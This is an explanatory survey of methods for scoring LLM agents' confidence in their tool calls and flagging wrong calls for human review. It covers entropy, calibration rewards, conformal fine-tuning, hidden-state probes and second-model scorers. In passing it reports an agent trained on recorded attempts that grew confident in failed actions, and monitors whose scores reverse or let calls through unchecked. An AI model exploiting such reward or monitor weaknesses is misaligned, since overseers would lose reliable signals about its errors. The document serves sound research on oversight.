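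The agent, Qwen2.5 7B, was tested on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The table gives the AUROC for using the score at one step of an attempt to predict whether that attempt would succeed.

| Score | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low token entropy, before training | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Low token entropy, after training | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
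| Stated confidence, before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, after training | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Before training, the token probabilities were much more useful than the agent's own estimate. Training cut the average entropy about sixfold, and in two of the three environments low entropy became a sign of failure. In those two environments, a monitor built on the original agent's entropy would have tended to rate failed attempts as more reliable than successful ones.

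The training method may have contributed to this. In this part of the study, the agent learned from recorded attempts and received half a point of reward for reproducing the recorded action, whether or not that attempt had succeeded. It could therefore earn reward by becoming more certain of actions from failed attempts. The labels describe whole attempts, so the figures don't show how well entropy identified individual wrong actions.

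### Temperature scaling

The cheapest repair leaves the model's weights alone. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant *T* before computing the confidence score, with *T* chosen to minimise log loss on labelled cases from outside the training data. For a choice between two actions,

$$\log\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{1-c_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

If calls with a confidence of 0.99 are right 80% of the time, a temperature of 3.3 lowers their confidence to 0.80. The same temperature lowers 0.95 to 0.71 and 0.999 to 0.89. If the shop applies the temperature only when calculating the score, the agent's actions don't change.

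With two options, this rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so the shop would review the same calls. With more options or several tokens, temperature can reorder some calls, but it adds no information about which are right.

Changing the temperature can't undo a bad reward either. Reinforcement learning adds a term to the log-odds, while temperature divides them. If a mistaken grader has raised the probability of `250` from 0.4 to 0.990, a higher temperature will bring it closer to 0.5 but never below, so `25` can't become the preferred refund again. The best temperature may also differ between kinds of call, and the shop has to fit it again after each round of training.

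### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues propose a short round of supervised fine-tuning as the last stage of training. For maths and trivia, they had the model generate its own answers and kept the first correct one. Using the model's own answers matters because other people's solutions can disrupt the way it already reasons. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the original maths solutions reduced its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%.

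The training set also contained correct and incorrect answers, each paired with the question of whether it was right and the reply "Yes" or "No", because correct answers alone wouldn't teach the model how often it is wrong. With these examples, the maximum likelihood argument applies to whether an answer is correct.

The repair made thresholds much easier to use. In one test, the model looked up documents for a trivia question only if its confidence fell below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. The repaired model's lookups rose from 2% to 84%. The gain in ranking was smaller. When each model looked up documents for about a fifth of the questions, accuracy rose by 8.3 points with the repaired model and 7.9 with the original.

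All the results come from one small model tested on the kinds of questions it was trained on. Its trivia accuracy without documents also fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%. The shop would first have to find out which of the refund agent's own refunds were correct.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another repair changes the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes a reward that subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

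$$R = Y - S(q, Y)$$

Here *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *q* is the model's stated confidence, and *S* is a scoring rule such as the squared error $(q-Y)^2$. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

Wang and Zhang's confidence reward lacks this property. If $w_+$ and $w_-$ are the weights for correct and wrong answers, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $c\,[w_+p - w_-(1-p)]$ for confidence $c$. This is linear in $c$, so the best choice is always the highest or lowest possible confidence. With equal weights, the expected reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct is highest when its confidence is near 1. Their recipe may still separate correct from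 wrong solutions, but its scores needn't match the probability of being correct. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that pairs of rewards for correct and wrong answers can make a model overconfident or underconfident, depending on their shape.

Adding a calibration term can also interfere with learning the task. Ma and colleagues prove that updates to improve accuracy can conflict with updates to reduce calibration error. Their method separates the two objectives. On maths and coding tests, it matched GRPO's accuracy and had the best calibration of the methods they compared.

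*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applies a squared-error reward to an agent acting in a live environment. In each of 120 training rounds, the agent made six attempts at each of four household tasks. The outcome of each attempt was the label for every confidence the agent stated during it, so nobody had to label individual actions.

The study tested four versions of the reward. Much of the fall in calibration error came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

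Ranking also improved, though by less. Over the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to 56–66%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

The gain was mainly in recognising difficult tasks, since none of the four versions met the researchers' preset criterion for telling successful from failed attempts at the same household task. In the text adventures, the ability to tell successful from failed attempts improved in the first few steps, but the researchers couldn't establish that the confidence reward was responsible. Each version had only one training run. The shop could use such an agent to send difficult cases to staff early, but would have less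 reason to trust the agent to spot a wrong refund in a case that looks easy.

### Conformal fine-tuning

The last repair comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to decide how many possible actions a planner should keep open. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, built it into the fine-tuning of a language model that plans a robot's moves in a small grid world. The robot has six possible actions, such as turning left or picking up an object, and the planner works as follows:

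1. For each of several hundred calibration missions, find the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct action in the plan.
2. For a target of 95%, choose a threshold δ so that this lowest probability is at least δ in about 95% of the missions.
3. At each step of a new mission, list every action with a probability of at least δ.
4. If the list has one action, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

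If $\mathcal{C}(t)$ is the list at step *t*, the guarantee is

$$P\bigl(\text{the correct action is in } \mathcal{C}(t) \text{ at every step}\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

with α at 0.05 here. It requires new missions to come from the same distribution as the calibration missions, and those calibration missions must not have shaped the model. It also assumes that the person answers correctly.

Calibration alone can satisfy this guarantee by asking for help all the time. Fine-tuning aims to reduce the number of requests. CoFineLLM adds a penalty to the usual supervised loss when the correct action is on the list but a rival is too:

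$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{\mathcal{B}} \psi(p_y,\delta)\,\max(p_{\max}-\delta,\, 0)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the average NLL of the correct actions in a batch $\mathcal{B}$, $p_y$ is the probability of the correct action, and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability of any other action. The factor ψ is close to 1 when the correct action is above the threshold and close to 0 when it is below. Training recalculates δ periodically as the model changes.

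Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on 4,000 missions and tested it on 400 others, averaging over three runs.

| Model | Steps needing help | Missions with no help | Missions completed correctly, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 12.7% | 41.2% | 98.7% |
| Conformal fine-tuning | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |

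Ordinary supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and the conformal penalty added a further gain. That further gain nearly disappeared at the higher target of 96%, where the model needed help on 14.4% of steps without the penalty and 13.3% with it.

Another test used 80 missions in a different grid with different objects. Conformal fine-tuning cut requests for help from 11.7% to 6.0% of steps, and the fine-tuned model completed 98.1% of missions correctly. The formal guarantee doesn't apply to this test because the missions came from a new distribution.

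In the first row of the table, the original model was confidently wrong so often that the threshold had to fall until every list included all six actions. When overconfident errors are rare, the guarantee offers less protection against them. If the planner is confidently wrong in only 3% of missions, a 95% target can leave the threshold high enough that the robot carries out every one of those errors without asking for help. The guarantee is also an average over all missions, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the plans carried out without help are correct.

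Before the refund agent could use this method, the shop would also have to generate a short list of candidate amounts and make sure the correct one was on it. A robot with six actions can compare them all, but a refund can be any amount.

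## Detecting wrong tool calls from the agent's own probabilities

The shop can score the one call its agent wrote, even if nobody can list every possible refund. Yeats and colleagues tested how well such a score detects wrong calls. They gave 750 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard to each of 18 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, several fine-tuned for tool use. The perplexity of the call had a mean AUROC of 0.62 for models of about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for models of 70 billion. Simple classifiers that use the models' hidden states mostly scored above 0.80, although part of their advantage may come from the choice of test requests.

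### Types of tool-call error

A checking program compared each output with the known correct call and sorted it into one of seven outcomes. The table gives an example of each outcome for the refund agent and the counts for xLAM-2-8b, a model fine-tuned for tool use.

| Outcome | Refund example | Calls by xLAM-2-8b | Would a format check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | `amount=25` | 654 | |
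| Incorrect value | `amount=250` | 41 | No |
| Type error | `amount="twenty-five"` | 34 | Yes |
| Missing parameter | no `amount` at all | 11 | Yes |
| Syntax error | a missing bracket | 5 | Yes |
| Unnecessary call | a refund when the customer only asked a question | 3 | No |
| Invented name | `send_refund`, which doesn't exist | 2 | Yes |

A program that compares each call with the tool's definition would reject 52 of the 96 wrong calls with almost no compute. 41 of the other 44 have a wrong value. A detector can therefore score well on the full set by finding errors that such a program would already catch.

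Yeats and colleagues dropped four models that got about a fifth or more of the requests wrong. In 13 of the remaining 14, wrong values were the most common error, accounting for 36–59% of each model's errors. *Agent Seer* (2026), which describes a pipeline that writes test scenarios from tool specifications, found a similar pattern, with 223 argument failures from inaccurate values, 31 from types and 11 from names. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) treats choosing the wrong tool and filling in the parameters wrongly as separate errors.

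### How well perplexity and summed NLL do

Individual models differed widely from these averages. Yeats and colleagues report a spread of ±0.22 for the smaller models and ±0.11 for the larger ones. AUROC can't exceed 1, so if those are standard deviations across models, some small models almost certainly gave their wrong calls a lower perplexity than their right ones. The test sets were also small, with only about 20 to 37 errors among each model's 225 held-out calls.

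Ye and colleagues got better results from the same leaderboard with eight models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the task, the average AUROC was 0.71–0.80 for mean NLL (which ranks calls exactly as perplexity does), 0.71–0.81 for summed NLL, and 0.66–0.78 for the NLL of the least likely token. Ye and colleagues used different models, scored only Python requests and excluded unparseable outputs, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

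Measuring disagreement among ten extra samples per request had no clear advantage over summed NLL. For the wrong call with `year=1882`, every sample did the same thing as the original, so disagreement did not reveal the model's uncertainty.

On the hardest tasks, which required several calls and a choice of functions, withholding the 30% of calls with the highest NLL caught a little over half of all the errors and raised accuracy among the remaining calls from 79% to 86%. But even among the 10% of calls with the lowest NLL, about 7% were wrong on these tasks and about 2% on the simplest ones. A shop would have to withhold nearly every call to stop those errors.

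### Calls that should not happen at all

*T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where Gemma 3 4B had to find the area of a triangle, but its only tool was a body-mass-index calculator. The model called the calculator anyway and entered the triangle's height as a person's height.

Researchers tested several detectors on tool calls made when no available tool fit the request. They set each detector's threshold to block 5% of the calls for requests that did need a tool, then measured the share of inappropriate calls it blocked. RelyToolBench and MetaTool are two other collections of tool requests.

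| Detector | Berkeley | RelyToolBench | MetaTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed NLL | 20.6% | 8.7% | 11.2% |
| Output entropy | 34.9% | 15.0% | 6.9% |
| Asking the model if its call is right | 37.2% | 19.2% | 34.7% |
| T-Lens | 52.2% | 55.2% | 16.5% |

Summed NLL stops at most about a fifth of these calls. Ye and colleagues found that it worked fairly well on mixtures that included similar requests, with an AUROC of 0.78–0.81, but AUROC also includes performance at thresholds that would block far more than 5% of the necessary calls.

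T-Lens uses the model's own vocabulary to turn the contrast between words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable" and their opposites into directions in the space of hidden states. One direction measures uncertainty, and another measures whether the tool applies to the request. The detector combines both measurements with output entropy and needs no labelled wrong calls. On the Berkeley requests, it came close to a classifier trained on labels, which stopped 56.0%.

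On RelyToolBench and MetaTool, removing entropy from T-Lens did no harm. Malagnino and colleagues conclude that the mismatch was visible in the hidden state but not in the output tokens. However, T-Lens may mostly be detecting a general negative evaluation rather than tool fit specifically. A version built from word pairs unrelated to tools, such as "happy" and "unhappy", still stopped 53.8% of the inappropriate Berkeley calls on average, compared with 56.4% for the original version under the same procedure.

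T-Lens's threshold also transferred badly to live users. It was set on expert-written requests to block 5% of necessary calls, but it blocked 18.8% of necessary calls on live users' requests. T-Lens tests only whether the model should call a tool at all, so it does not cover the refund agent's error.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's hidden states. Yeats and colleagues used logistic regression:

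$$p(\text{wrong} \mid z) = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

Here *z* is the hidden state at the last token of the call, a list of several thousand numbers, and *w* holds one learned weight for each. They trained a separate probe at every fifth layer on 70% of each model's calls and tested it on the rest. For most models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. Probes worked best in the middle and late layers, and their average AUROC was about 0.06 higher for the largest models.

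To test whether a probe can detect kinds of mistakes it hasn't seen, it was trained on wrong values, missing parameters and syntax errors, then tested on unnecessary calls, invented names and type errors. The test was then repeated with the two groups swapped. For many models, the probe's AUROC was still above 0.75 in both directions.

However, reviewing the false alarms would take a lot of time. A threshold that caught 90% of errors also flagged about 34% of correct calls for the 70-billion-parameter models and 50–60% for the small ones. If 100 of 1,000 calls were wrong, a reviewer would have to read 396 calls to find 90 errors, even at the 34% rate.

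The mix of programming languages makes the AUROC figures harder to interpret. Of the 750 requests, 150 were in Java or JavaScript, and the models did much worse on those. Qwen3-8B got 59 of them wrong, but only 25 of the 600 Python requests. Based on the published accuracies, a score that only detected the language would have an AUROC of 0.78 for this model, and between 0.68 and 0.79 across all 14 models. A probe could easily learn this shortcut, which might also explain some of the transfer between error types.

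An additional test avoids this problem. On 35,781 Python requests from Glaive, another public collection, probes on five small models had an AUROC of 0.92–0.98. They did slightly worse when the only errors were wrong values. But when Yeats and colleagues trained a wrong-value probe on one collection and tested it on the other, AUROC peaked at about 0.70–0.75. A team that trains its probe on a public dataset should expect results closer to that lower range.

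The earlier paper *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of up to 86%, but its results for wrong calls are less encouraging. Its probes, which read only the last layer of three models, caught 53–62% of them. The paper reports higher recall than methods based on repeated sampling, but that comparison uses the probe's recall averaged over right and wrong calls. For wrong calls alone, sampling caught more on two of the three models. On the third, Qwen-7B, the probe was 74% accurate, while accepting every call would have been 83% accurate.

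### Probes on models fine-tuned for tools

Yeats and colleagues also compared five small models trained to follow general instructions with four fine-tuned for tool use. Probes scored about 0.05 higher in AUROC on the general models.

The gap was wider between two models built on the same base. Probes had an AUROC of 0.90–0.95 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general model, and 0.72–0.83 on Hermes-3, the tool-tuned one. When set to catch 90% of errors, the probes also flagged 15–35% of Llama's correct calls and 50–60% of Hermes-3's.

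This may reflect the mix of errors more than the fine-tuning itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 53% of requests right, and 79% of its errors were type errors. Hermes-3 got 84% right, and 31% of its errors were type errors. Errors are easier to detect with a probe when most of them are alike. Tool fine-tuning may have removed the mistakes that were easiest to detect, leaving a higher proportion of wrong values. The comparison covers only probes, so it doesn't show whether tool fine-tuning also makes perplexity less useful.

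### Tool vectors

It is possible to look for a wrong choice of tool before the model writes anything. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* does this by building a vector for each tool:

1. Take two or three example requests that should use the tool.
2. Run the model over each prompt and record the hidden state at its last token.
3. Average those states to get the tool's vector.

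For a new request, the method computes the cosine similarity between its hidden state *h* and each tool vector $v_i$, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. The gap score is the difference between the two highest similarities:

$$\text{gap}(h) = \cos(h, v_{(1)}) - \cos(h, v_{(2)})$$

A small gap means the request is almost equally close to two tools, so the choice is more likely to be wrong. The table compares the gap's AUROC on the Berkeley requests with the AUROCs of two scores from output probabilities. The first score is the log-probability of the tool name the model wrote. The second is the margin between the two most probable full names among all the candidates.

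| Model | Errors | Gap | Log-probability of written name | Full-name margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 19 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The gap did better than the written name's log-probability on both Gemma models, though the difference was clear only on the smaller one. The full-name margin did best on all three models, so in this test the output probabilities held at least as much information as the hidden-state gap. But the margin is slower to compute, since scoring every name took 150–446 milliseconds per request on these models, while the gap took less than a tenth of a millisecond once the model had read the prompt.

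These figures are very imprecise because each model made only 10 to 19 errors. A more serious flaw is that the researchers built some tools' vectors from their descriptions, because those tools had no example requests to spare. Where only one tool on a list had examples, the gap was about four times wider, and the models almost never chose the wrong tool. Checking whether a list had two or more tools with examples gave an AUROC of 0.72–0.75. Within the lists that had two or more such tools, the gap's AUROC was only 0.51–0.63.

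A retest on MetaTool had 252–284 errors per model and examples for every tool. The gap's AUROC was 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.53 for Qwen 3 4B and 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B. The margin between the first tokens of the two most likely tool names, which also takes almost no extra compute, had AUROCs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.80 for the same three models.

The gap also does not help correct calls. When the researchers took the 10% of Gemma 3 4B's Berkeley calls with the smallest gaps and switched each to the nearest tool, they fixed one call and broke 19.

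### Why hidden states might hold more, and what a probe costs

The NLL is one number per token, while the hidden state used to compute it has thousands. Some of these may reflect facts that barely affect the next token, such as whether a tool suits the request. Earlier layers may also hold information that later layers discard.

The model assigns a probability to `250` before writing it. By the closing bracket, the model has processed the amount together with the rest of the call and the conversation, so its hidden state could reflect a conflict that did not affect its choice of amount.

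But a probe's advantage over perplexity comes partly from its labels. It learns what errors look like in a particular set of calls, while perplexity uses no examples. A fairer comparison would train a second classifier on the token probabilities with the same labels.

Running a probe costs almost nothing, but building one takes more work:

- **Labels.** Yeats and colleagues used 525 labelled calls per model, and an agent that rarely errs would need many more.
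- **Access to the model.** The shop needs the weights and software that exposes the hidden states. vLLM gave Yeats and colleagues only those of the last layer, so they ran each finished call through other software by teacher forcing.
- **Retraining.** Fine-tuning changes both the hidden states and the mistakes. Some of the structure can survive: when the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B used each other's tool vectors, their middle layers kept 78–93% of their accuracy at identifying the requested tool. The shop would still have to test its probe on new labelled calls after every round of training, and retrain it if performance had dropped.

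### Which errors likelihood catches

Yeats and colleagues report perplexity for groups of error types but not for each type, so any judgment about which types likelihood can detect has to rely partly on how the errors arise. Likelihood should work best when the model was undecided, as with the stray `year` argument or a choice between two similar tools. It should also flag many garbled calls, though a format check would catch those anyway.

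The agent's own probabilities are a much weaker signal when the error is habitual. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made about 278 type errors in 750 calls, which suggests that it gave the wrong format fairly high probability. A format check catches these errors whatever their probability. Calls to unsuitable tools are harder to detect because they can be well formed, and summed NLL missed about four-fifths or more of them.

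Plausible wrong values are the biggest problem, because they are common and no format check will catch them. The amount's NLL may reveal an error when the agent splits its probability between 25 and 250, but not when it has learned to refund the order total. Another model may not have learned the same error, and Zhao and colleagues find that a second model's likelihoods are particularly useful for locating wrong values. But even a separate judge can be misled by its input. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judges Follow the Reference* that judge models preferred a wrong value that was visible to them to a correct one whose source was hidden.

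## Scoring an agent's actions with a second model

A second model that hasn't learned to refund the order total can assign a probability to the refund agent's call. The agent's own perplexity, the score Yeats and colleagues tested, can't provide this information.

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor on this idea for agents whose vendors hide token probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the surrounding software intercepts it.
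2. A second model, the scorer, reads the same conversation and tool description as the agent, plus the proposed call. The scorer is usually an open-weight model with 14 to 32 billion parameters.
3. The scorer processes all this in one or two forward passes and writes at most a single token.
4. The software turns the scorer's probabilities into a confidence score.
5. The score either decides whether a person reviews the call or goes back to the agent along with the tool's result.

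A 14-billion-parameter scorer on one GPU typically took 0.12 to 0.16 seconds to score a call. Zhao and colleagues point out that running the scorer while the tool runs hides this delay entirely. But a refund could then go out before its score arrived, so the shop would have to hold each payment until it had the score. If the scorer times out, the monitor lets the call through, which keeps the agent running but leaves that call unchecked.

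### The four readouts

Let $q$ be the scorer's probability, $v$ the argument values in the call, $r$ the customer's request and $c$ the rest of the context. The simplest readout is the log-likelihood of the values, $\log q(v \mid r, c)$, which the scorer computes by teacher forcing.

To discount values that are common in any refund call, the next readout subtracts the likelihood of the same values with the request withheld:

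$$\log q(v \mid r, c) - \log q(v \mid c)$$

Suppose the order lookup shows a total of 250 dollars, so the scorer gives `250` a probability of 0.85 without the customer's message and 0.90 with it. The difference in log probability is log(0.90/0.85), or about 0.06 nats, so the message provides almost no evidence for that amount. If the message raises the probability of `25` from 0.01 to 0.08, the difference is about 2.1 nats, even though `250` still has a much higher probability.

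Zhao and colleagues call this readout request-PMI, where PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. They adapted it from *Surface Form Competition* (2021), which used a similar contrast to choose among possible answers to a question. Some answers are likely whatever the question, so the 2021 method divides each answer's probability given the question by its probability given a short prompt that fits the type of question but leaves out most of the question's content.

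The contrast can't exceed $-\log q(v \mid c)$. If `250` already has a probability of 0.85 without the message, its contrast can't rise above 0.16 nats, even when the full refund is correct because the customer wrote that all ten items arrived smashed. A rare wrong amount whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 with the message has a contrast of 2.3 nats. Request-PMI can therefore make a correct but ordinary call look more doubtful than an unusual one.

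The third readout is the verdict. The software prompts the scorer with a yes-or-no question about whether the call is correct and normalises the probability of "YES" against that of "NO". Xie and colleagues do the same when a model checks its own answer.

The last readout, tool-choice competition, measures whether the scorer assigns a higher likelihood to the function the agent called than to similar functions (four in the main test). It ignores the amount, so it would not help with the refund error.

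### The comparison with stated confidence

Zhao and colleagues used only benchmarks where a program can check whether an action is right, by running it or by comparing it with a recorded answer, and they took no labels from a judge model. They tested five agents from three model families: two sizes of a closed frontier model, one open-weight frontier model, and two sizes of another open-weight model. They don't name the models.

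The best-known result comes from LiveCodeBench, a set of hard programming problems. On 139 solutions by one of the closed models, the verdict had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. However, the scorer was a large open-weight model, and the method is meant to rely on cheap ones. With a 32-billion-parameter scorer, the verdict's advantage was only 0.022, pooled over 2,439 items from five other sets of tasks.

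Reading the probability of the scorer's verdict seems to work better than asking for a stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues compared the two using the same Qwen3-32B scorer, changing only the readout. Using the probability of the verdict token instead of a stated confidence between 0 and 100 raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six sets of tasks, and by 0.02 on the sixth, where the request left out a required argument.

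The advantage over the agent's stated confidence depends on the model family. On multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, the verdict beat the stated confidence of both closed models but roughly tied with that of the three open-weight models, which assessed themselves fairly well there. On xLAM, a collection of single tool calls, request-PMI beat the stated confidence of all three open-weight agents. The margin was 0.26 to 0.28 for the two agents whose stated confidence was close to useless, and 0.07 for the third. On database queries, the verdict (0.733) and the agent's stated confidence (0.715) were statistically indistinguishable.

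A shop that wants to know whether the scorer is worth running should therefore first test how good its own agent's stated confidence is.

### Why resampling fails

When token probabilities aren't available, researchers usually measure how often repeated samples from the agent agree. But when Zhao and colleagues sampled the two closed models at a temperature of 0.8, the models still repeated 94–96% of their calls exactly.

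When samples rarely disagree, their agreement can't distinguish many wrong calls from right ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 calls are wrong and the samples disagree on only 50. Even if all 50 are wrong calls, the other 150 wrong calls tie with every right one, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.625. In the experiment, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.57–0.62 for the closed models, compared with 0.72–0.77 for the scorer's likelihood readouts.

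All five samples agreed on roughly 95% of xLAM problems. Agreement can't rank the calls on those problems, but the scorer's likelihood still separated right calls from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72. This result is the most relevant to overconfident errors because it shows that a second model can detect many of the errors these agents would repeat.

The scorer has no such advantage when the agent varies more. For the two agents in the third family, agreement had an AUROC of 0.76–0.81, and no readout or combination of readouts clearly beat it. Resampling still takes more compute, because it needs several full generations from the agent.

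Agents aren't always this repetitive. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks at a temperature of 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, consistency across runs was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. Tasks with a more consistent order of tools had a success rate of 90%, compared with 61% for the rest. Consistency in the arguments had no significant relation to success. Some of the arguments were search phrases and message texts, where different wordings can be equally good, so this result doesn't show that a varying refund amount would be harmless. The findings do suggest resampling is better at revealing uncertainty about the plan than uncertainty about a value.

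Samples can also agree on a wrong answer outside tool use. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from graduate-level science questions with 50 samples each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeating whole tasks and taking a vote added at most two points of accuracy.

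### Which readout catches which error

Zhao and colleagues argue that likelihoods catch wrong argument values and the verdict catches calls that are wrong as a whole. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-32B scoring one of the closed models. AppWorld simulates everyday apps that an agent controls by writing code. NESTFUL contains sequences of calls that feed into one another.

| Tasks | Verdict | Likelihood | Request-PMI | Agent's stated confidence |
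|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 0.894 | – | – | 0.788 |
| Berkeley, short structured calls | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.714 | 0.636 |
| Berkeley, parallel calls | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.577 |
| NESTFUL | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.620 |
| Berkeley, required argument withheld | 0.517 | 0.573 | – | 0.528 |
| xLAM | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.710 |

The results support the argument less firmly than the paper suggests. In the second to fifth rows, where argument values are supposed to be the main risk, the better likelihood readout beats the verdict by only 0.003, 0.001, 0.049 and 0.056. The better readout also changes from row to row. Plain likelihood is barely above chance on the short Berkeley calls, and request-PMI is the weakest of the four scores on NESTFUL.

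A separate test on NESTFUL provides stronger support. The correlation with the number of correct argument values in each call was 0.41 for likelihood and 0.02 for the verdict. For detecting a wrong choice of function, tool-choice competition reached an AUROC of 0.681, while the verdict reached 0.592.

The verdict's AUROC also depends on how the verdict is obtained. On xLAM, it was 0.720 when the scorer generated its reply freely, but near chance when the researchers forced the replies "YES" and "NO" and compared their probabilities.

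*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) reports a much worse result for yes/no verdicts. In this study, models of up to 8 billion parameters checked one another's answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the verifier's probability of "Yes" was near chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The verifier's perplexity on the other model's answer had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy.

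The size of the scorer may explain much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter scorer matched a 32-billion-parameter one to within 0.015 on likelihood, but the larger scorer gave significantly better verdicts in six of nine comparisons. A team that can run only a small scorer would do better to use likelihoods than verdicts.

### When likelihood runs backwards

In some settings, a higher likelihood from the scorer means that a call is more likely to be wrong. This happens when the wrong call looks ordinary and the correct call needs an unusual value. The refund error is an example if the scorer also assigns the order total a high likelihood.

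Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop's agent issues 100 refunds. Forty are for the order total, and 30 of those are wrong. The remaining 60 are for other amounts, and 6 of those are wrong. If the scorer gives every order total the same high likelihood and every other amount the same lower one, the AUROC is 0.16. Reversing the sign of the score raises the AUROC to 0.84.

Then a new courier starts crushing whole boxes. Now 38 of the 40 order totals are right, but only 40 of the 60 other amounts are. The original sign would have an AUROC of 0.70, but the shop has adopted the reversed sign, which has an AUROC of 0.30, so the monitor would tend to let wrong calls through and hold back right ones.

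Zhao and colleagues therefore use labelled cases to choose the sign of each readout, and they warn against reusing that sign on a different kind of task. They call the method training-free, and the scorer's weights do stay fixed, but the shop still needs labelled refunds before it can trust the direction of the score. Bouchard and Chauhan found a similar reversal in an agent's own probabilities on telecom support tasks, so a second model doesn't remove this problem.

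A combined score is safer when nobody knows what kind of error to expect. Zhao and colleagues average the ranks that the verdict and the likelihood assign, after correcting their signs. Across six kinds of single-call task, this average was never more than 0.019 below the best readout, while the verdict alone fell as much as 0.180 below it and likelihood alone as much as 0.165. A trained combination did no better than the average.

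### Sending doubtful calls to a person

The most direct way to use the score is to let the agent execute the highest-scoring half of its calls and send the rest to a reviewer. The last column of the table follows from the published accuracies. Choosing half the calls at random would send 50% of the errors to review.

| Cases | Right, all cases | Right, accepted half | Errors sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
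| Berkeley | 69.2% | 74.3% | 58% |
| xLAM | 36.7% | 52.4% | 62% |
| tau2-bench, whole attempts | 77.2% | 86.7% | 71% |
| NESTFUL, planted errors | 61.3% | 83.2% | 78% |
| xLAM, planted errors | 54.2% | 84.3% | 83% |

On the Berkeley calls, a reviewer who used the scores to pick half of the calls to read would see only slightly more errors than one who picked half at random. The largest gains are in the last two rows, where the researchers corrupted one call in each trajectory. These planted errors are probably easier to detect than an agent's own mistakes, which tend to be plausible because the agent gave them enough probability to generate them.

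Tests with planted errors show that the score can help choose which calls to review when reviews are limited. Reviewing the lowest-confidence call in each trajectory repaired 92% of the planted errors on xLAM and 65% on NESTFUL, compared with 42% and 40% when the call was chosen at random.

### Returning the score to the agent

Zhao and colleagues also tried giving the score to the agent. After each step, the agent received the tool's result with a confidence number attached, then chose its next action. They tested this on 193 tasks from NL2BASH, which require shell commands, and on 417 harder AppWorld tasks. As a control, some runs used a random number between 0 and 1 instead.

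| Attached to each result | NL2BASH success | AppWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| Notice of an audit, no number | 38.9% | – |
| Random number | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| Verdict | 43.0% | – |
| Request-PMI | 47.2% | – |
| Likelihood | 49.7% | – |
| Combined score | 51.8% | 73.1% |

The combined score raised performance on both benchmarks by 12 to 14 points compared with no number. On AppWorld, however, the random number did just as well. Any number seems to have prompted the agent to do something useful there, and the score did not predict which tasks would succeed.

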